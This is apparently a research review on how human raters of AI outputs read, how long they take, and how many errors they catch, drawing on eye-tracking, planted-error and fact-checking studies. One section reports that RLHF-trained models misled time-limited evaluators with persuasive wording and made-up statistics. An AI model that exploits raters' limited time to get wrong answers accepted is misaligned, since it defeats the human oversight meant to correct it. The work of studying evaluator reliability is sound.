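Raters reread the prompt or a response in 54% of trials. They reread the response they eventually chose in 38% of trials, the rejected one in 25% and the prompt in 26%. When they reread anything, they usually finished with the response they chose, perhaps to confirm their decision. In about three quarters of trials, raters never went back to the prompt, so they had to rely on their memory of it to judge whether the responses followed it.

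*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when people read normal, unblurred text. Its dataset, IFLLM, records 59 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers asked AI models about topics they had chosen from a list and then rated the answers, while software used their webcams to estimate where they were looking.

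On average, these workers paid most attention to the early part of a response. They usually reached the end of short responses quickly and then looked back over them, but with long responses they spent more time near the beginning. They were also more likely to prefer a response they had read further into. This may be because people keep reading what they like, but a rater might also favour a response partly because they have seen more of it.

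Workers read very differently. Some read steadily to the end, others stopped partway and went back to what they had already seen, and some barely read the response at all. Chang and colleagues saw this even after removing 24 of the original 83 workers, based on how much of the responses they looked at and how well they summarised the conversations. Raters whose work is checked less closely may well read less.

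Webcams show only roughly where someone is looking, so IFLLM is better evidence about parts of a response than about single words. Chang and colleagues also rescaled every session to the same length for their analysis of reading patterns, so their results don't give a speed in words per minute.

### How fast do they read?

In PreferRead, raters who agreed with each other spent an average of 315 ms per word on the responses, and raters who disagreed spent 338 ms. These speeds are about 190 and 178 words per minute, well below Brysbaert's average of 238 for non-fiction.

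The blurred screen probably explains much of the difference. Moving a mouse along a line is harder than moving the eyes, and the blur keeps people from starting to read the next word early. In a pilot, 20 of 68 participants mentioned the mouse tracking in their comments, and seven of them disliked it because it slowed them down. Raters also spend time comparing two responses, which ordinary readers don't do.

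The conversion to words per minute is somewhat uncertain because de Langis and colleagues don't specify whether they averaged over every word or only over the words that raters covered. If they averaged only over covered words, which made up 58% of the text, then 315 ms per covered word is 183 ms per word of text, and the raters moved through the text at about 328 wpm rather than 190. The lower speeds fit the paper's description of the measure better, but we can't rule out the higher ones.

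Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC DATASET*, used a real eye tracker, but with only 24 participants and much shorter responses, averaging 58 words. The participants all had at least a master's degree and could decline prompts they didn't know enough about. They read and rated two responses one at a time, then chose between them.

These raters made 0.78 fixations per word, and their first fixation on a word lasted 340 ms on average. If later fixations were about as long, they spent about 265 ms per word, or 226 wpm. Allowing for eye movements between fixations lowers this to about 210 wpm, close to ordinary reading speed. The participants knew that researchers were recording their eyes, and 58 words is short enough to read properly. Raters facing two long responses at home may therefore read less carefully.

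The raters didn't look directly at 51% of the words, far more than readers usually skip, and their fixations were unusually long. Some of this may come from the eye tracker, which took only 60 measurements a second and so could have missed short fixations or merged neighbouring ones.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also found that people spent slightly more time per word on rejected responses, whereas PreferRead's raters left more of the rejected text unread. The two results are compatible, because a rater can read a confusing response slowly and still give up before the end. The OASST-ETC responses were also very short, and their "rejected" labels came from an older dataset, so they may not match the participants' own choices.

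To study whether AI-generated text takes longer to read than text written by people, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, had GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, rewrite 496 news articles while keeping the facts the same. They trained another model on eye-tracking records from earlier studies and used it to predict how long people would spend on each word, rather than measuring anyone reading the articles.

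| Average per article | Human version | AI rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 511 words | 496 words |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Predicted reading speed | 261 wpm | 257 wpm |
| Predicted total time | 117.1 seconds | 115.6 seconds |

The predicted difference is 3.5 ms per word, but the model was typically off by 15 or 16 ms per word when Cekini and colleagues tested it on new texts. Random errors should mostly cancel out over 496 articles. But the model was trained on data from people reading human-written text, so its predictions for AI-generated text could be consistently too high or too low, and averaging wouldn't correct that.

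The AI rewrites used longer and rarer words, which slow reading down, but the words were also easier to predict from context, which speeds it up. Brysbaert's formula, which uses only word length, predicts that the rewrites would be about 6% slower to read, while the model predicted a difference of about 1.5%. So far there is little reason to think raters need a different reading speed for AI-generated text.

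### Does agreement show that raters read enough?

Companies often judge raters by how often they agree with each other, since there may be no answer key. In PreferRead, reading more of the text made no measurable difference to agreement. Raters who agreed had covered 58% of the words on average, and those who disagreed had covered 57%. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm rating quality.

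That conclusion depends on treating agreement as a measure of quality, which it often isn't. Suppose a response reads well but has a false claim in its last paragraph. Two raters who stop before the end may both prefer it. A third who reads to the end and rejects it will be the only one who found the error, but will look like the least reliable rater because they disagree with the other two.

The comparison also uses average coverage, which doesn't show whether a rater read the sentence that mattered. There was also little agreement to explain. PreferRead's raters scored 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their choices matched the original dataset's labels 59% of the time, not far above chance. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because people want different things from a helpful response.

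Other signs of careful reading are just as hard to interpret. Raters who reread a section were more likely to agree with others, but those who went back and forth between the two responses were more likely to disagree. Raters who disagreed also read slightly more slowly. Some pairs were probably hard to judge, so people took longer over them and still disagreed. A company that dropped its slow or hesitant raters might lose the ones who considered hard cases carefully.

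A rater may look closely at a strange claim and still choose the response that contains it. In one PreferRead example, the prompt asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response included an off-topic claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The rater spent a relatively long time on those words, then chose that response over one that suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. We don't know why, and we couldn't tell from the choice alone that the rater had noticed anything odd.

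### How long do raters take?

Some researchers publish how long their raters spent on each item, and a few also set a minimum or recommended maximum time. A maximum doesn't show how long raters actually took, since a rater allowed 20 minutes may use only five.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) timed professional annotators from an in-house team on conversations from the same collection that PreferRead used. They took a median of 47 seconds, and a mean of 57, to decide which of two responses was more helpful. If the items were as long as PreferRead's, at 356 words including the prompt, the annotators would have had to read at about 450 wpm to finish one in 47 seconds, or 370 wpm to finish one in 57 seconds.

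This estimate is rough, because He and colleagues selected their conversations differently and don't say how long the conversations were. To exclude breaks, they also subtracted any pause of more than 30 seconds without activity on the screen. This may have removed some reading time, since someone can read 100 words in 30 seconds without touching the mouse. Still, the figures suggest that professional raters working at their own pace may skim even fairly short responses. When the same annotators later watched a replay of each session and explained their choice aloud, the explanation took nearly five times as long as the choice had.

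Raters seem to take much longer over long responses that they have to compare with a source. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators saw a question, a document and two long responses based on the document. They took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose the better response. When they also had to highlight the passages they liked or disliked and give reasons, they took only 36 seconds longer. CH-Wang and colleagues think this is because choosing a response already required annotators to read carefully and think about their reasons.

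Annotators highlighted about 115,000 words in 277 responses, or about 415 words per response. If the highlights didn't overlap, the average pair of responses had at least 830 words, and reading both once in seven minutes would require at least 119 wpm. This excludes the source document, so the annotators either read faster than that or didn't read everything.

Differences between raters can be larger than differences between tasks. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people rated pairs of stories, each roughly 500 words long, on six qualities. The fastest rater took a median of 108 seconds per pair, and the slowest took 418. If they spent all of that time reading and read both stories once, the fastest read at about 555 wpm and the slowest at about 144 wpm.

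One rater, who had extensive training in reading and analysing literature, read unusually fast, at 555 wpm. The researchers kept this person's data because the pace was steady and because leaving the data out changed the results no more than leaving out much slower raters did. But we would also expect a steady pace from someone who skims every story in the same way, and at 555 wpm even a trained reader is probably skipping words. Skimming may be good enough to judge a story's emotional depth, but it would be a poor way to check for contradictions.

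Experts may also use far less time than they are offered. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had 51 lawyers evaluate AI-generated legal work and encouraged them to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation. They averaged just under five minutes, completing 3,069 evaluations in about 242 hours, excluding the time for 56 that ran over 30 minutes. The average may make them look faster than they were, because they compared three pieces of work two at a time and had already read some of the text by the second pair.

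Checking facts takes longer. In a separate experiment, Chang and colleagues had workers compare two responses, pick one specific claim from each and search the internet for evidence about it. This took around ten minutes per pair, although the workers had to look up only two claims. Their accuracy ratings still correlated only weakly with each other (0.33 for one set of responses and 0.15 for another), perhaps partly because they could choose different claims to check.

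| Study | Task | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Choose the more helpful of two chat responses | Median of 47 seconds |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | Rate two stories of about 500 words on six qualities | Median of 5.2 minutes |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Choose between two long responses based on a document | Mean of about 7 minutes |
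| *JudgmentBench* | Score or compare AI-generated legal work | Up to 20 minutes recommended, about 5 used |
| Chang and colleagues | Compare two responses and look up one claim from each | About 10 minutes |

Researchers can also set a minimum time, but raters won't necessarily spend it reading. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) showed 251 volunteers pairs of opinion pieces and asked which one a human had written. The volunteers saw the first 150 words of each piece and had to wait ten seconds before answering. The fastest quarter of answers took under 10.6 seconds. Reading both previews in that time would require a speed of about 1,700 wpm.

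In 76% of cases, the volunteers didn't open the full text of either piece. The pieces averaged about 275 words, so the volunteers usually decided after seeing little more than half of each. Overall, 54% of their choices went to pieces by writers who had been warned about AI-detection software, but in the fastest quarter their choices were close to chance. The volunteers were unpaid and weren't judging quality, so paid raters might behave better. Still, a ten-second lock seems to have little effect beyond making people wait.

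### How fast would a rater have to read?

All these times come from research projects, and commercial raters may have more or less time. The table shows how fast a rater would have to read to finish everything once within different time limits, if they decided instantly and checked nothing. The word count should include the prompt, both responses and any source document.

| Words to read | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |
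|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 wpm | 200 wpm | 133 wpm | 80 wpm |
| 800 | 800 wpm | 400 wpm | 267 wpm | 160 wpm |
| 1,600 | 1,600 wpm | 800 wpm | 533 wpm | 320 wpm |

At 238 wpm, an average reader could finish the text with some time left in only four of the twelve combinations: 400 words in two, three or five minutes, and 800 words in five.

To read 800 words in three minutes, a rater has to read at 267 wpm, which is within the normal range for adults but faster than average. That leaves no time for anything else. If the rater spends one minute looking up a date, they have to read at 400 wpm. If they go back to compare two paragraphs, as raters did in about half of PreferRead's trials, they have to read even faster or skip something.

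A rater with one minute for two 400-word responses would need to read at 800 wpm. At 238 wpm, they would get a little over halfway through the first response, so they would have to skim both to give any opinion about the second. Reading 1,600 words in five minutes requires 320 wpm, which is faster than most adults read non-fiction.

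## How many errors do reviewers and raters catch?

To measure how many errors people miss, researchers have to know how many a text contains. Some plant errors, some search a flawed text thoroughly beforehand, and others use questions with agreed answers. Medical journals have used planted errors to test their peer reviewers, the experts who check research papers before publication. Reviewers can spend hours on a paper, so their results show how many errors people miss even when they aren't rushed.

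People may miss an error because they have too little time, know too little about the subject, have no source to check against, or find the wording persuasive. More time does little to help someone who doesn't know the subject or can't see the source, so it matters which of these causes made people miss errors in each study.

### Planted errors in medical papers

Fiona Godlee and two colleagues put eight errors into a paper that the BMJ, a British medical journal, was about to publish, then sent it to 420 reviewers. Just over half, 221, sent back a report. Smith (1997), the journal's editor, reported in *Peer review* that the median reviewer spotted two of the eight errors, nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none. Reviewers found about as many errors whether or not they knew who had written the paper, and whether or not they had to sign their reports.

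A larger trial at the same journal gave similar results. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent about 600 reviewers up to three papers over several months. Each paper had nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Their later analysis of the same trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), reported that reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the nine.

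The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how the researchers assigned participants to groups. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper identified this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection.

These figures may understate what the reviewers could have found. As Schroter and colleagues point out, some may have stopped looking once they had enough reasons to reject the paper. The reviewers were also unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study, so they may have made less effort than usual, or more because they knew that someone would examine their work. Raters can stop early too. In PreferRead, they left more of a response unread if they went on to reject it.

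Lack of reading time was probably not the main reason reviewers missed errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) reports that reviewers spent an average of 109 minutes on the third paper without training and 117 minutes with it, and they had spent longer on the first two. At 238 words per minute, a 4,000-word paper takes about 17 minutes to read, so they had time to read a paper of that length six times.

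Lack of knowledge explains some of the misses. After the first paper, some reviewers had a day of training and others received a package to study at home. On the second paper, reviewers who used the package found an average of 3.14 major errors, those who attended the training day found 2.96, and the untrained group found 2.13. The differences were no longer reliable on the third paper, about six months later. Just after training, reviewers still missed about two thirds of the major errors, so the short training gave them only a little of the knowledge they lacked.

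Reviewers were particularly bad at noticing errors about the study's context. A reviewer has to know the earlier research or look it up to judge whether a paper describes it fairly, whereas a flaw in the randomisation is visible in the paper itself. Similarly, raters need to know or look up the facts to catch a false claim, but they can find an internal contradiction from the text alone.

Missing information is also hard to notice. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* looks at how well reviewers judged whether 119 reports of medical trials adequately described nine items. The journals' usual reviewers judged an average of 5.03 of the nine correctly. Random guessing would have got 4.5 right if each judgment was a choice between adequate and inadequate. Researchers who had never reviewed a trial got 6.39 right with an online tool that took them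 through the items, which suggests that the usual reviewers often didn't check an item at all.

### Contradictions in a published trial

Reviewers needed to know about research methods to catch the errors planted in the medical papers, but finding a contradiction within a paper often takes only arithmetic. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people notice such contradictions in a real article about stem cells and heart failure. The researchers defined a discrepancy as two or more statements or results that can't all be true, and knew of 37 in the article before they began.

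Some discrepancies were simple. In a group of 200 patients, each patient is 0.5% of the total, so a figure of 18.1% is impossible. In another table, a measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, but the article gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7. Elsewhere, patients were apparently listed as attending check-ups after they had died or dropped out of the study.

Cole and colleagues asked 260 people to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies. Half were medical students, and the rest ranged from junior doctors to professors. Participants had no time limit, and those who reported their time took a median of 20 minutes. Together the participants found two more discrepancies, which brought the total to 39.

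On average, people found only 4.7% of the discrepancies. Most (62%) found none, although one person found 26. Only 18% found the discrepancy that people noticed most often. Nobody noticed that the article's figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart failure scale that has no negative values.

Participants who spent longer found more discrepancies, but the correlation was only 0.22, and the correlation with experience of publishing research was even weaker (0.13). Participants who had published research and spent at least the median time found 11.5% of the discrepancies. We can't tell from these correlations whether giving someone more time would help them find more, because people who enjoy the task or are good at it may choose to spend longer.

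People probably did so badly because many never did the checks. Lack of knowledge or a missing source doesn't explain the results, since most of the checks needed only the article and some arithmetic. When Cole and colleagues asked participants afterwards what they had been doing, many said they had been comparing the two groups of patients or looking for possible conclusions. Only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the main tables. This fits the experiments on the Moses illusion and missed contradictions, in which people read a sentence without comparing it with anything.

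The article was an extreme case, which Cole and colleagues chose because it had so many discrepancies. A reader who had found three or four might have seen little reason to look for more. Also, most of the discrepancies were in tables of numbers, which raters may see less often than medical researchers do. So raters won't necessarily miss 95% of contradictions in ordinary prose. But people who are told to look for errors evidently don't always compare the numbers.

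### Do slower reviewers find more errors?

Software engineers have better evidence on speed because they often record how long they spend checking code and how many defects they find. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of records, covering 371 and 246 programs. The developers used the Personal Software Process, in which people log their time and mistakes and review their own designs and code.

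Kemerer and Paulk compared the review rate, in lines of code per hour, with the share of defects that each review removed. Developers who reviewed faster removed a smaller share, even after Kemerer and Paulk adjusted for differences in ability and other factors. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, developers found nearly two thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews.

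A reviewer who checks 200 lines of code an hour spends 18 seconds on each line. If a line contains about ten words and symbols, the reviewer reads about 33 of them a minute, a seventh of the speed at which people read ordinary non-fiction. Code is denser than prose and a single wrong character can break it, so raters may not need to go this slowly. But a good checking speed can be much slower than a good reading speed. Even at 200 lines an hour, people checking their own programs missed a third or more of the defects.

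The developers chose their own speeds, so this wasn't an experiment on time limits. Slow reviewers may also be more careful in ways that a measure of ability doesn't capture. The true detection rates may be lower than the recorded rates, because the records leave out defects that nobody found.

This result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that slower readers were hardly better at noticing a repeated or missing "the". The two groups may have used their time differently. A developer who spends 18 seconds on a line can work out what it does, try an awkward value in their head, and look up where a variable came from. Someone who reads a sentence slowly may only be looking at the same words for longer.

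### Three minutes for a long passage

Researchers have tested short time limits most directly with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, the units into which language models divide text, or about 3,750 words if a token is about three quarters of a word. Pang and colleagues (2022) built the dataset and wanted questions that people could answer after a proper reading but not after skimming. To test the questions, they gave some people only 45 seconds with the passage.

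Pang and colleagues found that only about half of their questions about 3,750-word passages were answerable in 45 seconds, whereas people without this limit got 93.5% right. Reading a whole passage in that time would require 5,000 wpm. At 238 wpm, a person would read about 180 words, or 5% of it, so the timed readers could only search for words from the question. Both groups had the same passages and questions, so time explains most of the difference. But the writers had tried to make the questions resistant to skimming, so the time limit would probably lower scores less on ordinary questions. The questions also told readers what to look for, which a rater checking for errors doesn't know.

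Parrish and colleagues (2022) showed people arguments for two competing answers, one right and one wrong, to help them answer questions about a passage they had limited time to read. In *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*, each side could also reply to the other, but people did about as well without the arguments. A persuasive argument for the right answer apparently helped little when people couldn't read enough of the passage to tell which side was misrepresenting it.

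Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used QuALITY for a task much like a rater's. They hired 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each evaluator saw a passage, a question, two possible answers, and a response in which a model chose one answer and argued for it. One answer was correct, and the other was the wrong answer that had attracted the most votes. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

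To read the whole passage in three minutes, an evaluator would have to read at about 1,250 wpm and spend no time on the question or the response. At 238 wpm, they could read about 710 words, or 19% of the passage. Even at 600 wpm, they could read only about half.

Wen and colleagues also asked ten students who had programmed in Python to judge whether programs written by a model were correct. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. The table gives a range for each task because evaluators saw responses from several versions of the models.

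| Task | Time | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about a long passage | 3 minutes, used in full | 41% to 59% | 41% to 70% |
| Computer programs | Up to 10 minutes, about 9 used | 31% to 46% | 30% to 48% |

Someone guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time. The evaluators of the long passages therefore did little better than guessing in the best case and worse than guessing in the worst. Wen and colleagues had trained 45 evaluators and kept 35, mainly by removing those who were very inaccurate or agreed with whatever the model argued, so those who remained weren't careless.

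The passage in front of the evaluators contained the information they needed, so a missing source or lack of specialist knowledge can't explain much of the error. On average, they used all of the three minutes allowed, which suggests they wanted more time. People without a time limit had agreed on the correct answers, so the questions were answerable.

Wen and colleagues varied the model but gave every evaluator the same time limit, so we don't know how much better evaluators would have done with ten minutes. They did show that wording matters. On questions that two versions of a model both answered wrongly, evaluators accepted one version's answers about 24 percentage points more often than the other's. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. With time to look for those statistics in the passage, the evaluator might have found that they weren't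 there, so the effect of wording probably depends on how much time evaluators have.

The students checking programs made fewer wrong judgments, perhaps because they could run the code instead of judging it by its appearance. But some wrong programs passed all of the three to five simple tests that a student wrote, and the student then accepted them. Similarly, a rater who looks up two facts in a response and finds both correct has evidence only about those two facts.

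The models in this experiment each had about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and one was a version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Current models are far more capable and answer many more such questions correctly. The errors they still make may be harder to see, so we would need a new experiment to find out whether raters now catch a larger share of them.

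### Marking errors in generated summaries

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked 124 native English speakers, recruited through Prolific, to check 496 hotel highlights against the hotels' descriptions. Highlights are very short summaries that a model writes from a hotel's description and reviews to help travellers choose. The annotators marked the exact words that contradicted the description, took it out of context, or gave information that wasn't in it.

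Two people annotated each highlight, and they mostly marked different words. Schmidtová and colleagues measured the overlap with F1, a score that combines the shares of each person's markings that the other also marked. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical markings. The score was 0.28 for highlights of shorter descriptions and 0.34 for longer ones. When the two people also had to agree on the type of error, it fell to 0.11 and 0.20.

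Some annotators must have missed errors that others found, but many also marked errors that weren't there. Experts checked 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that annotators who couldn't quickly find a piece of information in the description assumed it was missing. The problem was worse with longer descriptions, even though the instructions encouraged annotators to use their browser's search function.

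An annotator can be sure that a claim is unsupported only after checking the whole description, as with the invented claim about commuters and e-books. They also have to allow for different wording, because searching for "pool" won't find "place to swim". An annotator in a hurry has to guess, and can mark a supported claim as unsupported or miss an unsupported one.

We can use the overlap to make a rough estimate of how many errors each person caught. Suppose each annotator catches a share *p* of the real errors, independently of the other, and a share *r* of everything they mark is a real error. If the two never make the same false mark, the share of one person's marks that the other also makes is

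overlap = *r* × *p*.

With an overlap of 0.3 and no false marks (*r* = 1), each annotator would catch about 30% of the errors. If half of the marks are false, as the experts' check suggests, each would catch about 60%. Even 60% is probably too high, because annotators' marks would overlap more than the formula assumes. Two people who can't find the same detail may both mark it as missing, and both are more likely to catch the obvious errors. This estimate is less reliable than a test with planted errors, but it suggests that one annotator will miss a large share of real errors even in very short texts.

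Schmidtová and colleagues planted a few errors as attention checks. For example, one highlight for a hotel in Dubai mentioned views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of annotators passed the checks, even though there was a bonus for passing. Annotators often marked too much, so some who failed may still have noticed the planted error. The researchers also reused an older set of judgments, in which each highlight originally had 30 judges. Only 19 to 22 were left after the researchers removed people who had failed a single check with a very prominent error, so about a third of the judges had missed the error or weren't paying attention.

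The researchers paid nearly £800 for the annotations and concluded that crowd workers aren't suited to tasks that involve longer source texts and judgments that may be subjective. They don't report how long people spent on each highlight, so we can't tell whether the annotators who failed had rushed. Taking more time isn't always enough. Chang and colleagues' workers spent about ten minutes on each pair, and their accuracy ratings still agreed only weakly.

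### Which causes can we separate?

The table shows how far each of the four causes could explain the errors that people missed. Most entries are judgments based on how the studies were designed, because the researchers seldom tested one cause while holding the others fixed.

| Study | Too little time | Too little knowledge | No source | Persuasive wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues | Unlikely, as reviewers took nearly two hours | Likely, as training helped briefly | Possible for errors about context | Not tested |
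| Cole and colleagues | Possible, but there was no limit | Unlikely for simple arithmetic | No, the contradictions were inside the article | Not tested |
| Kemerer and Paulk | Likely, as faster reviews removed a smaller share | Partly ruled out by allowing for ability | Unlikely, as developers checked their own work | Unlikely |
| Wen and colleagues, passages | Very likely | Unlikely | No, evaluators had the passage | Yes, as acceptance varied with the model |
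| Wen and colleagues, programs | Possible | Possible | No, evaluators could run the program | Possible |
| Schmidtová and colleagues | Possible, especially with longer descriptions | Unlikely | No, annotators had the description | Possible, as the highlights were promotional |

In most of these studies, people had the information they needed to find the errors, but raters often don't. Someone judging an answer to a general question may have no document to check it against, and must know the facts or search for them. Raters without a source may therefore miss more false facts than these results suggest, however much time they have.

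Wen and colleagues compared the effects of persuasive wording under controlled conditions, with the same questions and the same three minutes. The evidence on time is less direct. Kemerer and Paulk used records of people who chose their own speed. The QuALITY test compared a 45-second limit with no limit, but its questions were about the content of accurate texts. A direct test would give raters the same responses with the same planted errors, assign them at random to different time limits, and count both the errors they reported and the correct statements they wrongly marked. Without the second count, a group that marked more of everything would look more accurate.

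Such a test would probably show that extra time helps most when a rater has a source to search and knows which claim to check, as the evaluators did with QuALITY. Extra time should help much less with a wrong date that the rater has no reason to doubt, or with two conflicting numbers that the rater never thinks to compare. The planted-error studies suggest that even experts with plenty of time and instructions to look for problems can miss most of them.

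## How much can a rater check in a fixed time, and what would raise it?

We have no direct test of raters under different time limits, so below we estimate how much they can check by combining reading speeds, checking times and detection rates from different studies. The estimate is more useful for comparing ways to set up a rating task than for predicting how many errors a particular rater will catch.

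### Fitting reading and checking into the time allowed

A rater has enough time only if

*W*/*r* + *n* × *t* ≤ *T*,

where *W* is the number of words to read, *r* the reading rate in words per minute, *n* the number of claims the rater checks, *t* the minutes each check takes, and *T* the minutes allowed. Reading takes *W*/*r* minutes, so the rater can make at most (*T* − *W*/*r*)/*t* checks, rounded down. This leaves no time to reread, compare responses or think about the decision, so real raters will manage fewer.

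Suppose a prompt and two responses total 800 words, the limit is three minutes, and each check takes 30 seconds. A rater who reads at 300 wpm, the top of the normal range, needs 160 seconds to read everything, which leaves too little time for even one check. At 450 wpm, the rater finishes in 107 seconds and has 73 left, enough for two checks. But few people can read every word at 450 wpm, so the rater makes time for those checks by skipping some of the text.

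### From checks to errors caught

To catch an error, a rater has to read the words that contain it, notice that something may be wrong, and settle whether it is. The chance of catching it is therefore

P(caught) = P(read) × P(noticed | read) × P(settled | read and noticed),

where the bar means "given that".

P(read) is close to 1 for a rater who reads everything at normal speed. For a skimmer, a rough guess is normal reading speed divided by skimming speed, as in the earlier estimate from Duggan and Payne's results. P(read) will be lower near the end of a response, where the raters in PreferRead skipped the most.

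The chance that a reader notices an error in text they have read varies widely. People who underlined false information in short paragraphs found 69% to 80% of it, while readers of the stem-cell trial found under 5% of its discrepancies.

P(settled | read and noticed) depends on whether the rater has time for a check and whether the check gives the right answer. A rater who doubts four sentences and can check two will settle at most half of those doubts. Even a completed check can give the wrong answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge, using online research, whether sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. That figure includes correct judgments of accurate sentences, so the chance of recognising an inaccurate one could be higher or lower.

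The chances have to be conditional because the steps depend on each other. For example, if 100 responses have one error each, raters might read the faulty sentence in 60, notice the error in 30 of those, and settle 15. They would then catch 15% of the errors, which is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5. If we instead used 30 out of 100 as the chance of noticing, we would count the unread sentences against the raters twice and get 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 9%.

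Combining skimmers' P(read) with careful readers' P(noticed | read) is also a mistake, because the medical students' eye movements suggest that skimmers notice a smaller share of the errors they read.

The table applies the formula to the 800-word case for a rater who normally reads at 300 wpm. It assumes that the rater notices half of the errors they read, doubts four sentences in all, and gets three quarters of completed checks right.

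| | Reading at 300 wpm | Skimming at 450 wpm |
|---|---|---|
| Checks possible | 0 | 2 |
| Chance that the rater reads the error | 100% | 67% |
| Chance of noticing it, if read | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of settling it, if noticed | 0% | 38% |
| Chance of catching an error that needs a check | 0% | 13% |
| Chance of catching an error that needs no check | 50% | 33% |

With these numbers, skimming catches more errors only if more than about 57% of the errors need a check. The comparison assumes raters are equally likely to notice an error at both speeds, which favors skimming.

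### How long does a check take?

Thirty seconds is probably too short for checking anything a rater has to look up. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), people took an average of 2.53 minutes to judge whether a claim was true with the help of ten Wikipedia passages. The passages came to about 1,880 words, which would take nearly eight minutes to read at 238 words per minute, so people must have skimmed or searched them. The claims were written by people trying to fool readers, so ordinary claims may take less time.

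Jain and colleagues' raters got through 25.2 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. In a later round, with sentences on which an AI system had lower confidence, the rate fell to 14.2 an hour, or one every 4.2 minutes. These times may include pauses.

Thorough fact-checking takes much longer. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) reports that one person working without distraction needed over four hours to check a text of about 400 words and 20 sentences, or at least 12 minutes per sentence. Collecting evidence took most of that time, but the person also had to split sentences into claims and type the results into a file. According to *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), a professional fact-checker may spend several hours or days on one claim, though such claims are presumably harder than most in an AI response.

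| Source of the checking time | Time per check | Checks possible in 73 seconds | Time to read 800 words at 238 wpm and check five claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption in the example | 30 seconds | 2 | 6 minutes |
| Jain and colleagues, all sentences | 2.4 minutes | 0 | 15 minutes |
| Si and colleagues, with Wikipedia passages | 2.5 minutes | 0 | 16 minutes |
| Jain and colleagues, harder sentences | 4.2 minutes | 0 | 24 minutes |
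| *Factcheck-Bench* | 12 minutes | 0 | 63 minutes |

Checks take too long for skimming to help. To fit one 2.5-minute check into a three-minute limit, a rater would have to get through 800 words in 30 seconds, or 1,600 wpm. A rater who skims at 450 wpm still doesn't have time to complete a check, and misses errors they would have noticed at normal speed.

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the rater who reads 800 words at 300 wpm.

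| Change | Time left after reading | Complete checks |
|---|---|---|
| None: 3 minutes allowed, 30-second checks | 20 seconds | 0 |
| Reading rate of 238 wpm | 22 seconds short | 0 |
| 400 words instead of 800 | 100 seconds | 3 |
| A 1,000-word source to read as well | 180 seconds short | 0 |
| 5 minutes allowed | 140 seconds | 4 |
| 5 minutes allowed, 2.5-minute checks | 140 seconds | 0 |
| 10 minutes allowed, 2.5-minute checks | 440 seconds | 2 |

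The detection estimate varies even more across plausible values. If a rater reads everything, notices 80% of errors, has time to check every doubt, and gets 83% of checks right, they catch about 66% of errors. If a rater reads 53% of the text, notices 30% of the errors there, has time to check half of their doubts, and gets 60% of those checks right, they catch about 5% of all errors.

Because the chances multiply, a company gains most by improving the lowest one. Raising P(noticed | read) from 30% to 60% doubles the number of errors caught, while raising P(read) from 90% to 100% increases it by only a ninth.

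### Which errors can one reading reveal?

Of the five kinds of error, a rater can catch in one reading slips of wording, some internal contradictions, and false facts they already know are wrong. Looking back to confirm a contradiction takes a few seconds, but looking up an unfamiliar fact takes minutes.

To catch a misstated source or an unsupported claim, the rater also has to read the document, and its length adds to *W*. A 1,000-word report increases the 800-word task to 1,800 words, which takes about seven and a half minutes to read at 238 wpm, before any further checks. A rater who only wants to confirm one figure can search for it instead, and the search counts as a check.

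Some projects save time by showing people only part of the source. For *VeriTrail* (2025), a project on detecting unsupported claims, annotators saw only the 9 or 10 articles linked to each claim, to avoid overloading them. One of the researchers separately judged every claim with access to all the articles. Some claims needed evidence from outside the selection, and annotators also missed some evidence within it. A person who sees only a selection can find support for a claim but can't be sure that the full source has none.

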